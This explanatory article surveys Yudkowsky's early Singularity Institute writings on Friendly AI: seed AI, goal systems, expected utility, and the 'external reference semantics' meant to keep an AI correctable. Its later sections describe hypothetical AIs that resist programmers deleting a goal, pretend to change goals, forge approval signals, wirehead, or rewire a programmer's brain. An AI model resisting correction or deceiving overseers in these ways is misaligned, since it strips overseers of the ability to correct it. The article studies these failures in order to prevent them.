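# From goal systems to optimization processes in the Singularity Institute's early writings, 2001 to 2008

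## The Singularity Institute, its author and its documents

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American nonprofit that set out in 2000 to create a machine more intelligent than any human and to make sure it benefited people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and research fellow, wrote its main technical documents. These documents and the essays he published from 2007 onward are among the earliest sustained work on what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

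Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Brian Atkins provided the first funding, according to Yudkowsky's essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on the site Read the Sequences. On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky stated the ambition more strongly in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, writing that the Institute meant to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. Futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval they expected from it.

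In January 2013 the organisation renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had just sold its annual conference to Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two bodies wanted to stop people confusing them. Current copies of the early documents carry the new name on their title pages, though Yudkowsky wrote them a decade before the change.

Yudkowsky was twenty when the Institute opened. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* notes that he never attended college. He worked out many of his early ideas on the mailing lists of transhumanists, people who hope to improve human abilities through technology. His dated posts there show what he thought before the Institute existed.

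### Seed AI and Friendly AI

The Institute built its programme on two terms. The first was "seed AI", which Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for inventing in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post of 24 November 1999. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It makes itself more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. The cycle stops when the AI reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds at the scale of molecules. The programmers would therefore write only the initial version, and the AI would write most of the later ones.

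In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined the second term, Friendly AI, as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition has no upper limit, and covers everything from an AI that runs a city's traffic lights to a superintelligence that manages all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky therefore ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard might work well at first but would fail once the AI outgrew it.

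Yudkowsky also asked designers to be conservative in the way a bridge engineer is. A cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, whereas a cautious forecaster of toll revenue assumes that few cars will cross. For Friendly AI, the engineer's caution meant planning for a self-improving AI that goes from its takeoff point to superintelligence in weeks or hours, has its own nanotechnology, and could probably hide its thoughts if it tried. It also meant assuming that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. He considered the rapid ascent the most likely course of events, not just a worst case.

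The term was slightly ambiguous from the start, since it could mean either a result or the way of building a machine that was supposed to achieve it. In the body of *Creating Friendly AI*, "Friendly" refers to outward behaviour and implies no particular mechanism inside the machine. In the glossary, though, an AI can count as "unFriendly" simply because its makers did not follow Friendly AI design principles, and the announcement of the Institute's tax status describes Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". By 2004 Yudkowsky was separating the two meanings more firmly, with "Friendliness" as the end and Friendly AI theory as the means.

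### Yudkowsky's view before 2001

At first, Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite of the view that an advanced AI needs carefully designed goals. In 1998 he published the first version of a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Its table of contents, which he posted in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, includes a section on "Interim Goal Systems" and another headed "No Asimov Laws", after the fixed rules that bind the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Interim goals were goals that an AI would reach through its own reasoning, whether or not anyone had given it any to start with.

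By February 1999 Yudkowsky was calling goals "not arbitrary but *entirely unnecessary*". In *Re: Posthuman mind control*, he gave this as the reason the superintelligences he imagined paid little attention to the goals they started with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was arguing with him at the time, asked why anyone should object to programmers giving a superintelligence respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If an objective morality existed, the machine should discover it and revise the value accordingly. In the same exchange, *Re: FAQ Additions*, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way to build an AI that reasons about itself and learns from observation without also letting it form new goals, which could conflict with the original ones.

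In the November 1999 post that defined seed AI, he added that he was certainly not worried about such a machine becoming humanity's nemesis. By September 2000 he had partly conceded the point. He wrote in a post, *Re: Goals*, that an AI still needed no initial goals to run, but he now believed programmers could give it default goals to act on in case life turned out to have no meaning. He had not believed this two years earlier, and it was close to what Bostrom had asked for.

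Yudkowsky (2004) later wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that at sixteen he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about how morality works. It had led him to think that he need only build a powerful self-improving process and send it on its way. He said the problem was so uncomfortable that he did not acknowledge it until he was twenty. He turned twenty in September 1999, so the mailing-list posts fit the date he gave.

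### The documents in order

*Creating Friendly AI* began in September 2000, when Yudkowsky put *Coding a Transhuman AI* aside to write what he expected to be a small companion paper. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he announced a draft for comment. It ran to 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. A month later he split the document in two. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* covered the theory of how an AI would think. *Creating Friendly AI*, which reached version 1.0 on 15 June, covered the theory of its goal system, the part of an AI that determines which outcomes are desirable and how that desirability passes to its actions. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, describes the book as a study of how to design friendly goal systems, rather than of intelligence or the particular goals an AI should have.

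Yudkowsky (2002) returned to intelligence in the next paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He treated a general intelligence as a large system of specialised, interdependent processes and described it on five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He announced a draft in April 2002, but the collection he wrote it for, edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, did not come out until 2007.

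*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, from May 2004, addressed what a Friendly AI should pursue, a question *Creating Friendly AI* had mostly left open. Yudkowsky's answer was, roughly, whatever humanity would agree in wanting if it knew more and thought faster. He complained in the text that nothing he had tried to write in the previous three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it, and that this essay had gone out of date in two days. A document's publication date may therefore not show what he believed at the time. The gap between writing and print was longer still for *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted by 2006 for a volume on global catastrophes that Oxford University Press published in 2008.

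By then he was writing mainly for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His essays there covered human reasoning, evolution, morality and AI, and the community site LessWrong later hosted them.

| Document | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *General Intelligence and Seed AI* | 2001 | How a self-improving AI would think |
| *Creating Friendly AI* | Draft for comment April 2001; version 1.0 on 15 June 2001 | The design of a benevolent goal system |
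| *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* | Draft 2002; in print 2007 | The layers of processes that make up a general intelligence |
| *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | 2004 | What a Friendly AI should pursue |
| *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | Draft by 2006; in print 2008 | AI as a danger to humanity and a possible remedy for other dangers |
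| Overcoming Bias essays | 2007 and 2008; later on LessWrong | Reasoning, evolution, morality, and AI as an optimization process |

### Utility and expected utility

The later documents use some terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Yudkowsky recalled in 2004 that when he first worked on the problem, he knew the mathematics but not the standard names, and "made up silly names" instead.

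A utility function is a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number saying how strongly an agent prefers it. An agent rarely knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it has to weigh each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest sum.

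Suppose a machine has to send a parcel, which will arrive either on time, with a utility of 10, or late, with a utility of 2. The parcel has a 70% chance of arriving on time by road and a 90% chance by rail.

- Road: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6
- Rail: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

The machine chooses rail. Adding 100 to both utilities gives 107.6 and 109.2, and the machine still chooses rail. Doubling both utilities would not change the choice either. The choice depends on how the outcomes compare with one another, and a utility of zero has no special meaning.

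Yudkowsky says he got this point wrong as a teenager. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another essay on Read the Sequences, he reconstructs an argument he made in 1997. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so that possibility adds nothing to the expected utility of any action. He concluded that people should act as though life has meaning and, since they cannot work out what that meaning is, build a superintelligence to find out.

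The cancellation is sound. If every outcome is equally good, that case adds the same amount to every action and cannot favour one over another. But the older Yudkowsky points out that this also holds if every outcome has a utility of 100, so the argument never needed meaninglessness to equal zero. He had thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, when it is only a way of recording preferences. His worse mistake, which no arithmetic could expose, was to assume that any mind able to work out what is right would feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his memory of the details and had not checked his old writings, but the posts of 1999 do show that he expected superintelligences to move beyond the goals their makers gave them.

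*Creating Friendly AI* uses the same style of reasoning to discuss which machines designers should pay attention to. Yudkowsky wrote that a traffic-control AI has power over the lives of a few million people, and an AI with advanced nanotechnology has power over billions. On a strictly arithmetical view, a 0.1% chance of the second should therefore matter as much as the certainty of the first. He denied being a strict arithmetical utilitarian, but still thought planners should consider how much is at stake as well as how likely it is.

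The formula describes which action an agent picks, not how it picks it, so the agent need not store a table of utilities. The formula is also an idealisation. Human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", as Yudkowsky conceded in 2004, and using one to describe a person's wishes means accepting some mismatch with what the person would decide.

In 2001 Yudkowsky described an advanced AI as a mind with a designed goal system, in which supergoals are valued for themselves and subgoals get their desirability from the supergoals they lead to. By 2008 he described it as an optimization process, meaning anything, with or without a mind, that steers the future into a small set of outcomes ranked high in some preference ordering.

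## How desirability flows from supergoals to subgoals

### Behaviour and cognition

*Creating Friendly AI* introduces goals with the example of a thermostat, which has no mind. It turns on the air conditioning when a house reaches 74 degrees and the heating when it falls to 72, which keeps the house near 73. Yudkowsky called this goal-oriented behaviour, meaning behaviour that steers the world, or a piece of it, towards some state or describable set of states. The thermostat's target is a set because the molecules in a house at 73 degrees can be arranged in an astronomical number of ways. Physicists treat each arrangement as a point in phase space, so Yudkowsky wrote that the thermostat steers towards a "particular volume of phase space". On a very hot day the house may pass 75 degrees, but it stays closer to 73 than it would without the thermostat. Yudkowsky's later definition of an optimization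 process also required no mind.

Yudkowsky distinguished goal-oriented behaviour from mere activity by looking for different responses that converge on the same result. He imagined a machine that moves along until it meets a number, then adds something to it. If it adds 5 to 62, it may have done so by chance, or it may always add 5. If it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, an observer can infer that its goal is 67 and predict that it will add 3 to 64. The machine might have an internal model of the number 67 and do the subtraction each time, or it might have a separate reflex for each number its ancestors met. With only reflexes, it could meet a number they never did, such as 61, and miss 67 by adding 8.

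A machine that does the subtraction is closer to what Yudkowsky called goal-oriented cognition. Such a mind has an image of the world as it is and another of the world as it should be, and it picks actions that it predicts will make the world match the second image. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its desires. For example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

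### Supergoals, subgoals and a worked example

Most plans have intermediate steps. Someone opens the door to get into the car, gets into the car to drive to work, and drives to work to do a job that brings in money. Yudkowsky called each step a child goal of the goal it serves, and called that goal its parent goal. These terms are relative, so the same goal can be the child of one goal and the parent of another. But a goal is a supergoal or a subgoal regardless of which other goal it is compared with.

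In a post of 7 June 2001, Yudkowsky explained why he insisted on the distinction. He kept hearing people argue that everyone has to do X because X is a child goal of Y. This argument establishes a link between X and Y, but it gives nobody a reason to do X unless Y is desirable.

*Creating Friendly AI* gives a numerical example of a small goal network, in which a mind must decide whether to bring about an event A. Doing so has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing so has a desirability of 8.94, so the mind chooses A. As a goal, A has a desirability of only the difference, 14.81, because the mind could have had 8.94 without it. If another event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E becomes a child goal of A and inherits 83% of 14.81, or 12.29.

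Now suppose that the desirability of B, a goal that A helps to bring about, falls to 10. The change passes down the chain:

| | Before | After B falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability of A | 23.75 | 19 |
| Desirability of not-A | 8.94 | 8.94 |
| Net desirability of A | 14.81 | 10.06 |
| Desirability of E | 12.29 | 8.35 |

E is just as likely to lead to A as before, but it has lost about a third of its value because of a change two steps away. Yudkowsky did not think real minds track desirability this precisely. Humans have a rough feel for how likely or desirable something is, and he doubted an AI would be any more intelligent for tracking desirability to nineteen decimal places. He also warned readers not to treat the boxes in his diagrams as data structures, since a single "goal" might stand for a mass of memories and generalised experience.

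### Why desirability follows causes

Desirability flows backwards along predictions, from an outcome to whatever the mind expects to cause it. Association alone is not enough, as Yudkowsky illustrated with an AI that has a camera, a microphone and control of a computer monitor. For this AI, a loud noise has a desirability of 100. During a thunderstorm it notices that loud noises follow flashes of light, and it has already learned that it can make a small flash with its monitor. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise, and expects the effect to work 95% of the time if they do. Flashing the monitor therefore has a 76% chance of producing the noise, which gives it a desirability of 76, minus 1 for the flash itself. After a small correction for real lightning that might strike anyway, flashing is 74.24 more desirable than not flashing.

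The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. In 76 of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis was true and a noise followed. In 4 it was true but no noise followed, and in 20 it was false. The silence rules out the first 76. The hypothesis holds in only 4 of the remaining 24, so the AI's confidence drops from 80% to about 17%, and the advantage of flashing drops to 14.99. That is still positive, so the AI tries again. After another failure, its confidence is about 1% and the advantage is slightly below zero, so it stops, without needing any equivalent of pain or frustration. Yudkowsky compared it with an AI in which desirability spreads by association, which would come to desire flashes themselves and keep flashing the monitor whether or not a noise followed.

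Desirability usually flows transitively. If C leads to B and B leads to A, then C normally inherits desirability from A. But C, B and A describe kinds of event, and kinds have exceptions. Most cases of C may lead to B, and most cases of B to A, while no case of C leads to A. Yudkowsky's later essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (November 2007) gives an example. Someone who wants to drive to a shop needs to get into the car. Ripping the door off with a steam shovel is a way of getting in, but a useless one, because the point of getting in was to drive away.

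Such exceptions need no special rule in what Yudkowsky called a "cleanly causal" goal system, which contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is a belief that one kind of event leads to another, and "desirability" is shorthand for leading to a supergoal. Once the AI believes that the steam shovel will not get it to the shop, the steam shovel is no longer desirable.

Yudkowsky claimed that a clean system could do anything an associative one could, and that a well-designed one would never run more than 1% slower. He offered this as a challenge to readers and did not prove it. The thunderstorm example supports the narrower claim that causal reasoning stops an AI from repeating useless actions.

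### Friendliness as the only supergoal

Yudkowsky's Friendly AI has one supergoal, Friendliness, and anything else is desirable to the AI only if it leads to Friendliness. Self-improvement, for example, should produce a more effective future AI. If that AI is Friendly, it will do more good, so self-improvement inherits desirability from that good.

In the 2001 design, a piece of self-improvement is desirable to the AI only if it serves Friendliness. This differs from ranking Friendliness above self-improvement. In a ranking, self-improvement would have a value of its own, and Friendliness would have to outweigh it whenever the two conflicted.

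The same reasoning applied when programmers wanted the AI to concentrate on improving itself before it helped the people around it. Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to make self-improvement a separate supergoal with a large desirability value. He thought the programmers should ask why they want the AI to improve itself, find that they want a more powerful Friendly AI to benefit humanity later, and give the AI that reason. His general rule was that the AI's goals should derive from one another in the same way that the programmers' goals do. He had already written in September 2000 that past a certain level of intelligence, programmers could specify an AI's supergoals but not its subgoals.

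That made a great deal depend on one goal, and in the same month Yudkowsky raised a difficulty with it. The best way to play chess is the same whether the player's ultimate aim is friendly or hostile, so an AI that spends its time on such tasks would learn a lot about its subgoals but very little about Friendliness. Yudkowsky feared that the top of the chain would therefore "remain crystalline and brittle". The 2001 design partly addresses this worry. Most of the AI's motivation comes from the good it expects to do in future, but it also attends to being Friendly now, which gives it continuing experience of what Friendliness involves.

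Goertzel (2002), who was building an AI called Novamente and had praised *Creating Friendly AI*, thought Yudkowsky's ordering of values would not last. In his theory of how minds work, stable value systems put abstract values above concrete ones. He considered being good to humans a concrete value, but Yudkowsky had placed it above more general ones, such as creating new ideas. Goertzel expected an AI that repeatedly rewrote itself to drift towards the more natural order and overturn its original values in the process. He acknowledged that his theory was a hypothesis and that nobody could calculate the probabilities.

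The two men disagreed about what controls the rewriting. If the AI chooses every change to itself by whether it will lead to Friendliness, it has no reason to demote Friendliness and could do so only by mistake. If its values also shift in ways its goal system does not choose, as Goertzel believed happens in complex systems generally, the chain of desirability offers much less protection. The arithmetic of the 2001 design cannot settle this, because it describes how an AI values its options when the goal system is working as intended.

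### Expected utility under another name

Yudkowsky described subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals". A cache stores results so that a computer doesn't have to work them out again. He wrote that an AI with enough computing power could do without subgoals and predict how far each possible action would fulfil the supergoals. He thought an AI able to reflect on its own goal system should regard this direct prediction as the ideal that its messier system approximates.

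He then described the ideal in words that translate directly into two formulas. The desirability of a possible world is the sum, over all supergoals, of how fully that world fulfils each supergoal, times how desirable that supergoal is:

D(w) = Σ Fᵢ(w) × Dᵢ

The desirability of an action is the desirability of each world that might result, weighted by its probability:

D(a) = Σ P(w | a) × D(w)

Yudkowsky specified the second step as an integral, the equivalent of a sum for a continuous range of worlds. The AI takes the action with the highest result. If we write *o* for *w* and U for D, the second formula becomes the one for expected utility, so the AI is an expected utility maximizer. The first formula only determines the utilities. A utility function can also rank outcomes in ways that no sum over separate supergoals could capture, but this difference disappears when Friendliness is the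 only supergoal, because a world's utility is then how fully it fulfils Friendliness.

The numbers in the worked example come out the same way. Suppose that without E the mind would end up with not-A, worth 8.94. With E, it has an 83% chance of A and a 17% chance of not-A. The gain in expected utility from E is:

(0.83 × 23.75 + 0.17 × 8.94) − 8.94 = 0.83 × (23.75 − 8.94) = 12.29

This is the figure E inherited through the network. The desirability of a subgoal is therefore a difference between two expected utilities, and the mind stores this difference for later use.

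In 2007 Yudkowsky approached the same subject from the opposite direction. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* opens with everyday planning but builds its formal account from four elements: outcomes, actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. Someone whose sister has pneumonia can give her penicillin, with a 90% chance that she lives, or withhold it, with a 30% chance. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3. The calculation assigns no value to penicillin itself. Instrumental values, as he now called subgoals, had "vanished entirely", and he reintroduced them only when he asked how anyone could do such calculations efficiently.

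A mind with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible plan, because a plan is a sequence of actions and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A planner that works step by step can reject a bad first action and discard every plan that begins with it, whereas a planner that treats each whole sequence as a single action has to evaluate them all. The chess computer Deep Blue did not divide the game into subgoals, but it could not follow every position through to a win or a loss. It instead scored positions by counting pieces and checking strategic features, which matter in chess only as guides to winning.

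The network of subgoals lets a mind work on part of a problem at a time and repair part of a plan when the world changes, but the mind has to keep its stored values up to date. Yudkowsky suggested using quick, local rules of thumb to invent a plan, then checking the whole path from action to supergoal before carrying it out. He also saw a place for rules that apply even when they look wasteful, such as leaving for the airport half an hour early. On most days the extra time gains nothing, but the rule is worthwhile on average because missing a flight is much worse than losing half an hour.

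### How programmers could vouch for a subgoal

A young AI may not always see why a subgoal is worth having. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell it that one thing leads to another, which he called a programmer affirmation. The AI treats the statement as evidence and compares how likely the programmers would be to make it if it were true with how likely they would be if it were false.

His example is the statement "curiosity leads to discoveries". The AI starts out thinking that there is only a 10% chance that this is so. Across 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

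| What the programmers say | Worlds where curiosity leads to discoveries | Worlds where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It does | 9,000 | 9 |
| It does not | 100 | 72,000 |
| Nothing | 900 | 17,991 |

If the programmers say that curiosity leads to discoveries, the AI must be in one of the 9,009 worlds in the top row. The statement is true in 9,000 of them, so its probability rises from 10% to 99.90%. Curiosity then becomes a subgoal in the ordinary way, because discoveries are useful and the AI now believes that curiosity leads to them.

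Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers. The result depends mostly on the 9, which reflects the AI's belief that programmers almost never affirm something false. If the AI expected them to do so in 1% of the worlds where curiosity is useless, instead of 0.01%, the 9 would become 900 and the probability would rise only to about 91%. Programmers therefore have a practical reason to be honest. If they label statements as 99% certain and one in five turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. Yudkowsky also acknowledged a circularity, because the AI's trust in its programmers rests partly on their own word. The AI can test their reliability against experience, but an AI that began by thinking their statements worthless might never accept any reassurance from them.

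Curiosity usually leads nowhere, so an AI that gave up on its monitor after two failures might give up on curiosity as quickly. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers tell the AI in advance that curiosity very rarely succeeds but is very valuable when it does. If the AI is 98% confident that about one attempt in a thousand will succeed, it takes 1,694 straight failures to bring its confidence down to 90%, and 8,483 to bring it down to 1%. A subgoal can be as persistent as a human drive if the AI expects it to fail most of the time.

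### When a subgoal tramples a supergoal

People often raised with Yudkowsky a failure he called a subgoal stomp, in which an AI pursues a subgoal so single-mindedly that it ruins the supergoal the subgoal was meant to serve. In his example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

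In a working Friendly AI this would be a blunder. The AI pursues the proof only because someone asked for it and its goal is to help people, so killing everyone would defeat the purpose. It could still happen if the AI failed to foresee the consequences, so Yudkowsky proposed simple checks, such as having the AI think much harder about actions that would affect a lot of matter. He was not very worried about this kind of mistake. He argued that an AI intelligent enough to dismantle the solar system would also see that people would object, and that the programmers would have seen many smaller blunders in the laboratory first.

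Yudkowsky was more critical of programmers who made the proof itself a supergoal. The programmers themselves treat it as a subgoal, since they want someone to be there to read the proof and would not kill six billion people to get it. An AI given the goal without its parent goals lacks those limits. Similarly, a machine that controls traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because it lacks the knowledge that running people over is bad. Yudkowsky noticed that people who wanted to control AI often proposed making a favourite subgoal absolute to close a loophole, but he thought this removed the context the AI would have needed to determine when to stop.

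Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. The article traces the scenario of an AI turning the solar system into computing hardware to solve the hypothesis to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though Yudkowsky had published a version in 2001. The proof makes the example outdated but doesn't affect the argument, which would work equally well with any problem that more computing power might help to solve.

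A clean network does not correct a wrong supergoal. In February 2002 a mailing-list correspondent posting as Zero Powers complained that the talk of supergoals and subgoals did not show how anyone could keep a far more intelligent AI friendly. Yudkowsky replied that it was only meant to clarify the question. He feared that an AI built only this way would keep its goals forever, even when they were plainly mistaken, because it would judge any proposed change to a supergoal by that same supergoal. To avoid this, the AI had to be able to doubt its supergoals.

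## How the 2001 design was meant to correct its programmers' mistakes

### Why an AI would refuse correction

An AI that is certain of its supergoals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. Yudkowsky illustrated this in *Creating Friendly AI* with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3. Its programmers decide that G3 is a mistake and try to delete it. If the AI stops them, its future self will pursue all three goals, so it predicts that all three will be fulfilled. If it lets them go ahead, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, so it predicts that only those two will be fulfilled. The AI judges these futures by its current goals, which still include G3, so it stops the programmers. It doesn't need to fear death or love freedom to do this. Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions, such as an AI that changes its goals to avoid being destroyed, though that AI would do even better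 by only pretending to change them.

In 2004, Yudkowsky restated the problem in standard terms. He wrote that an expected utility maximizer that can rewrite itself and has a fixed utility function "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". He had wanted a utility function that people could correct, even after the AI rewrote itself.

The second requirement rules out simply adding a part that updates the goals. In December 2002, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed machines that learn from human happiness, which would reinforce some of their behaviours and discourage others. Yudkowsky replied that the part that adjusts such a machine's goals could only make its current goals less likely to be achieved. He wrote that the machine "flash-freezes itself" once it can modify itself, deleting that part and keeping whatever goals it has at that moment.

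To show what this resistance might look like, Yudkowsky wrote four short dialogues in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. In the first, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that he meant something else and asks it to revise its goals. Nothing in those goals makes his objection matter, so the AI answers that revising them would make the copies less likely, and carries on.

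The second dialogue adds an obvious fix, a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the AI's goals. The AI now gives up the copies, but decides to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction and fill galaxies with satisfied brains. When he objects, it agrees that he is dissatisfied now but says he soon won't be. The fix only moves the certainty from the original goal to the goal of satisfying the programmer.

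### Goals as hypotheses

Subgoals do not cause this trouble, because the AI drops a subgoal once it no longer expects the subgoal to lead to a supergoal. The AI can even approve of this in advance, since evidence against a subgoal is likely to turn up only if the subgoal really is useless, and dropping it in that case helps achieve the supergoal. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to work the same way, but a supergoal can be mistaken only if there is something for it to be mistaken about.

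External reference semantics was his attempt to supply this. The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself. Yudkowsky contrasted this with two other ways the AI might read its own goal. Suppose it stores a description of Friendliness, such as "fulfil requests and respect people's wishes", in a concept labelled G0025. It might take its goal to be any of the following:

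- **Achieve whatever G0025 contains.** The AI can replace the contents with something easier and count that as success. This is wireheading, in which the AI replaces the thing it should achieve with the signal of success.
- **Achieve this particular description.** Swapping in an easier goal no longer helps, because the resulting future would not match the description. But a programmer's improvement would not match it either, so the AI resists the programmers as it did over G3.
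- **Achieve the thing that this description approximates.** Editing the description does not change the thing itself, so the AI gains nothing by making it easier. It can still accept a correction, because the correction may bring the description closer to the truth.

Yudkowsky compared the AI's beliefs about Friendliness to beliefs about the sky. An AI can change the colour in its concept of the sky from blue to green, but the sky stays blue. He thought an AI that confused its thoughts with the world would discover its mistake when its predictions failed. If it relabelled a hot stove as cool, it would expect its sensors to report a cool stove, but they would report a hot one. The comparison is weaker for Friendliness, because the AI has no sensor for it and at first has only what the programmers tell it.

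Uncertainty about Friendliness also gives the AI a reason to keep learning. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of meeting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. The plan's chance of being Friendly is then:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The 81% is a minimum, since a plan might be Friendly by luck even if the description is wrong. In most decisions, the uncertainty makes no difference because it affects every option equally. If a rival plan has an 80% chance of meeting the description, it scores 72% and still ranks below the first plan. The uncertainty does matter when an action would affect what the AI can learn. For example, an AI that cuts itself off from its programmers loses its chance to discover what is wrong with its description.

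The AI can see this without knowing what it has got wrong. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that cannot decide whether Friendliness is X or Y. It has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. These figures are the same whether the answer is X or Y, so asking is the better choice.

The programmers' answers then count as evidence, just as their statement about curiosity did. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI begins 90% confident that an action is Friendly. If the programmer condemns the action, the AI's confidence falls to 0.1%. If the programmer says nothing, it rises to about 95%, because programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions than on good ones.

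This reverses the argument about G3. If the three goals are the AI's best guess at Friendliness, the programmers' wish to delete G3 is strong evidence that G3 was never part of Friendliness. A future self without G3 would be more likely to do what the AI is trying to do, so the AI accepts the deletion even without a separate goal of obeying its programmers.

### False probabilities and circular trust

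Yudkowsky warned that this could easily go wrong. A designer might attach a number to each supergoal, let the programmers' messages raise or lower it, and call the number a probability. Such a system is equivalent to one with several goals of different strengths, which the messages raise or lower. He wrote, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." The supergoals would become proxies for whatever signal adjusts the numbers, and the AI would pursue that signal, putting it in the same position as the AI that planned to rewire its programmer's brain.

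An AI that treats its programmers' messages as evidence should gain nothing by forging them, whereas an AI that pursues the signal itself has a reason to forge it. An honest programmer is much more likely to write "this is Friendly" if it is true. The AI can forge that message whether or not it is true, so an AI that was 90% confident before the forgery should still be 90% confident afterwards. The designer therefore has to give the AI a correct picture of where messages come from, as well as the right formula for updating its beliefs.

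The AI also gets that picture from the programmers, whose reliability it accepts partly on their own word. Yudkowsky described this circularity as "not fatal, but ... both irreducible and real". It does no harm if the programmers are reliable. For example, if they express 95% confidence in each of 100 statements and 95 prove true, their claim to be reliable was correct even though it was circular.

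This circularity limits how far the AI can trust its programmers. Suppose a mature AI reads about human nature and concludes that there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are thoroughly self-deceived. Nothing they say can then raise its confidence in a claim above 99.8%, because self-deceived programmers would say the same thing. Writing the belief into the source code does not help, since the AI will eventually realise who wrote the code. Yudkowsky thought this limit applied to telling any general intelligence anything, and did not consider it a fault of the design.

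An honest mistake does limited damage, because programmers who are wrong about one question may still have taught the AI sound methods for checking it. Programmers who lie about something fundamental, however, might also have lied about how to detect lies and whether the AI can trust them. An AI that caught them could discard nearly everything they had taught it, which Yudkowsky called a "philosophical crisis". If the AI had only its programmers' word to go on, it would have little left to help it resolve the crisis.

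### Finding the reasons behind the programmers' views

Shaper/anchor semantics was meant to teach the AI why its programmers held their views, so that it would not have to rely only on what they told it. Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a traffic-control AI whose supergoal is "Travelness". The programmers tell it that vehicle 4,383 should reach its destination at 40 miles per hour, then say the same about vehicle 4,384, and so on for thousands of vehicles, without ever giving it a general rule. A falling refrigerator then hits all the programmers before they can mention vehicle 4,145.

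The AI could still form an opinion about vehicle 4,145. It might predict that the programmers would have said 40 and assume that what they would say tomorrow is already true today. It might expect Travelness to follow a pattern, as most things in the physical world do. Or it might work out that the programmers had been applying a general rule to one vehicle at a time.

Even very weak reasoning would be enough for the AI to move the vehicle. If the AI gives a 10% chance to Travelness being constant over time and a 10% chance to the programmers saying 40, it has a 1% reason to send the vehicle at 40 and no reason to do anything else. If a programmer then suggests 39 with 0.001% stated confidence, the AI will still think 40 more likely. Yudkowsky called this a "tiny, tiny amount of programmer independence". This independence lets the AI notice when a statement does not fit with the others and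 may be a mistake.

In people, what Yudkowsky called shapers take the place of the general rule. Shapers are the causes that influence which supergoals a mind settles on. He imagined someone proposing that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half as much as other people's. Most listeners would reject this because they believe in moral equality. That belief comes from a tendency to demand a reason for treating anyone as an exception, which in turn comes from the habit of expecting everything to have a cause. An AI that learned the shapers, and not just the listeners' verdict on surnames, could also judge cases that nobody had raised.

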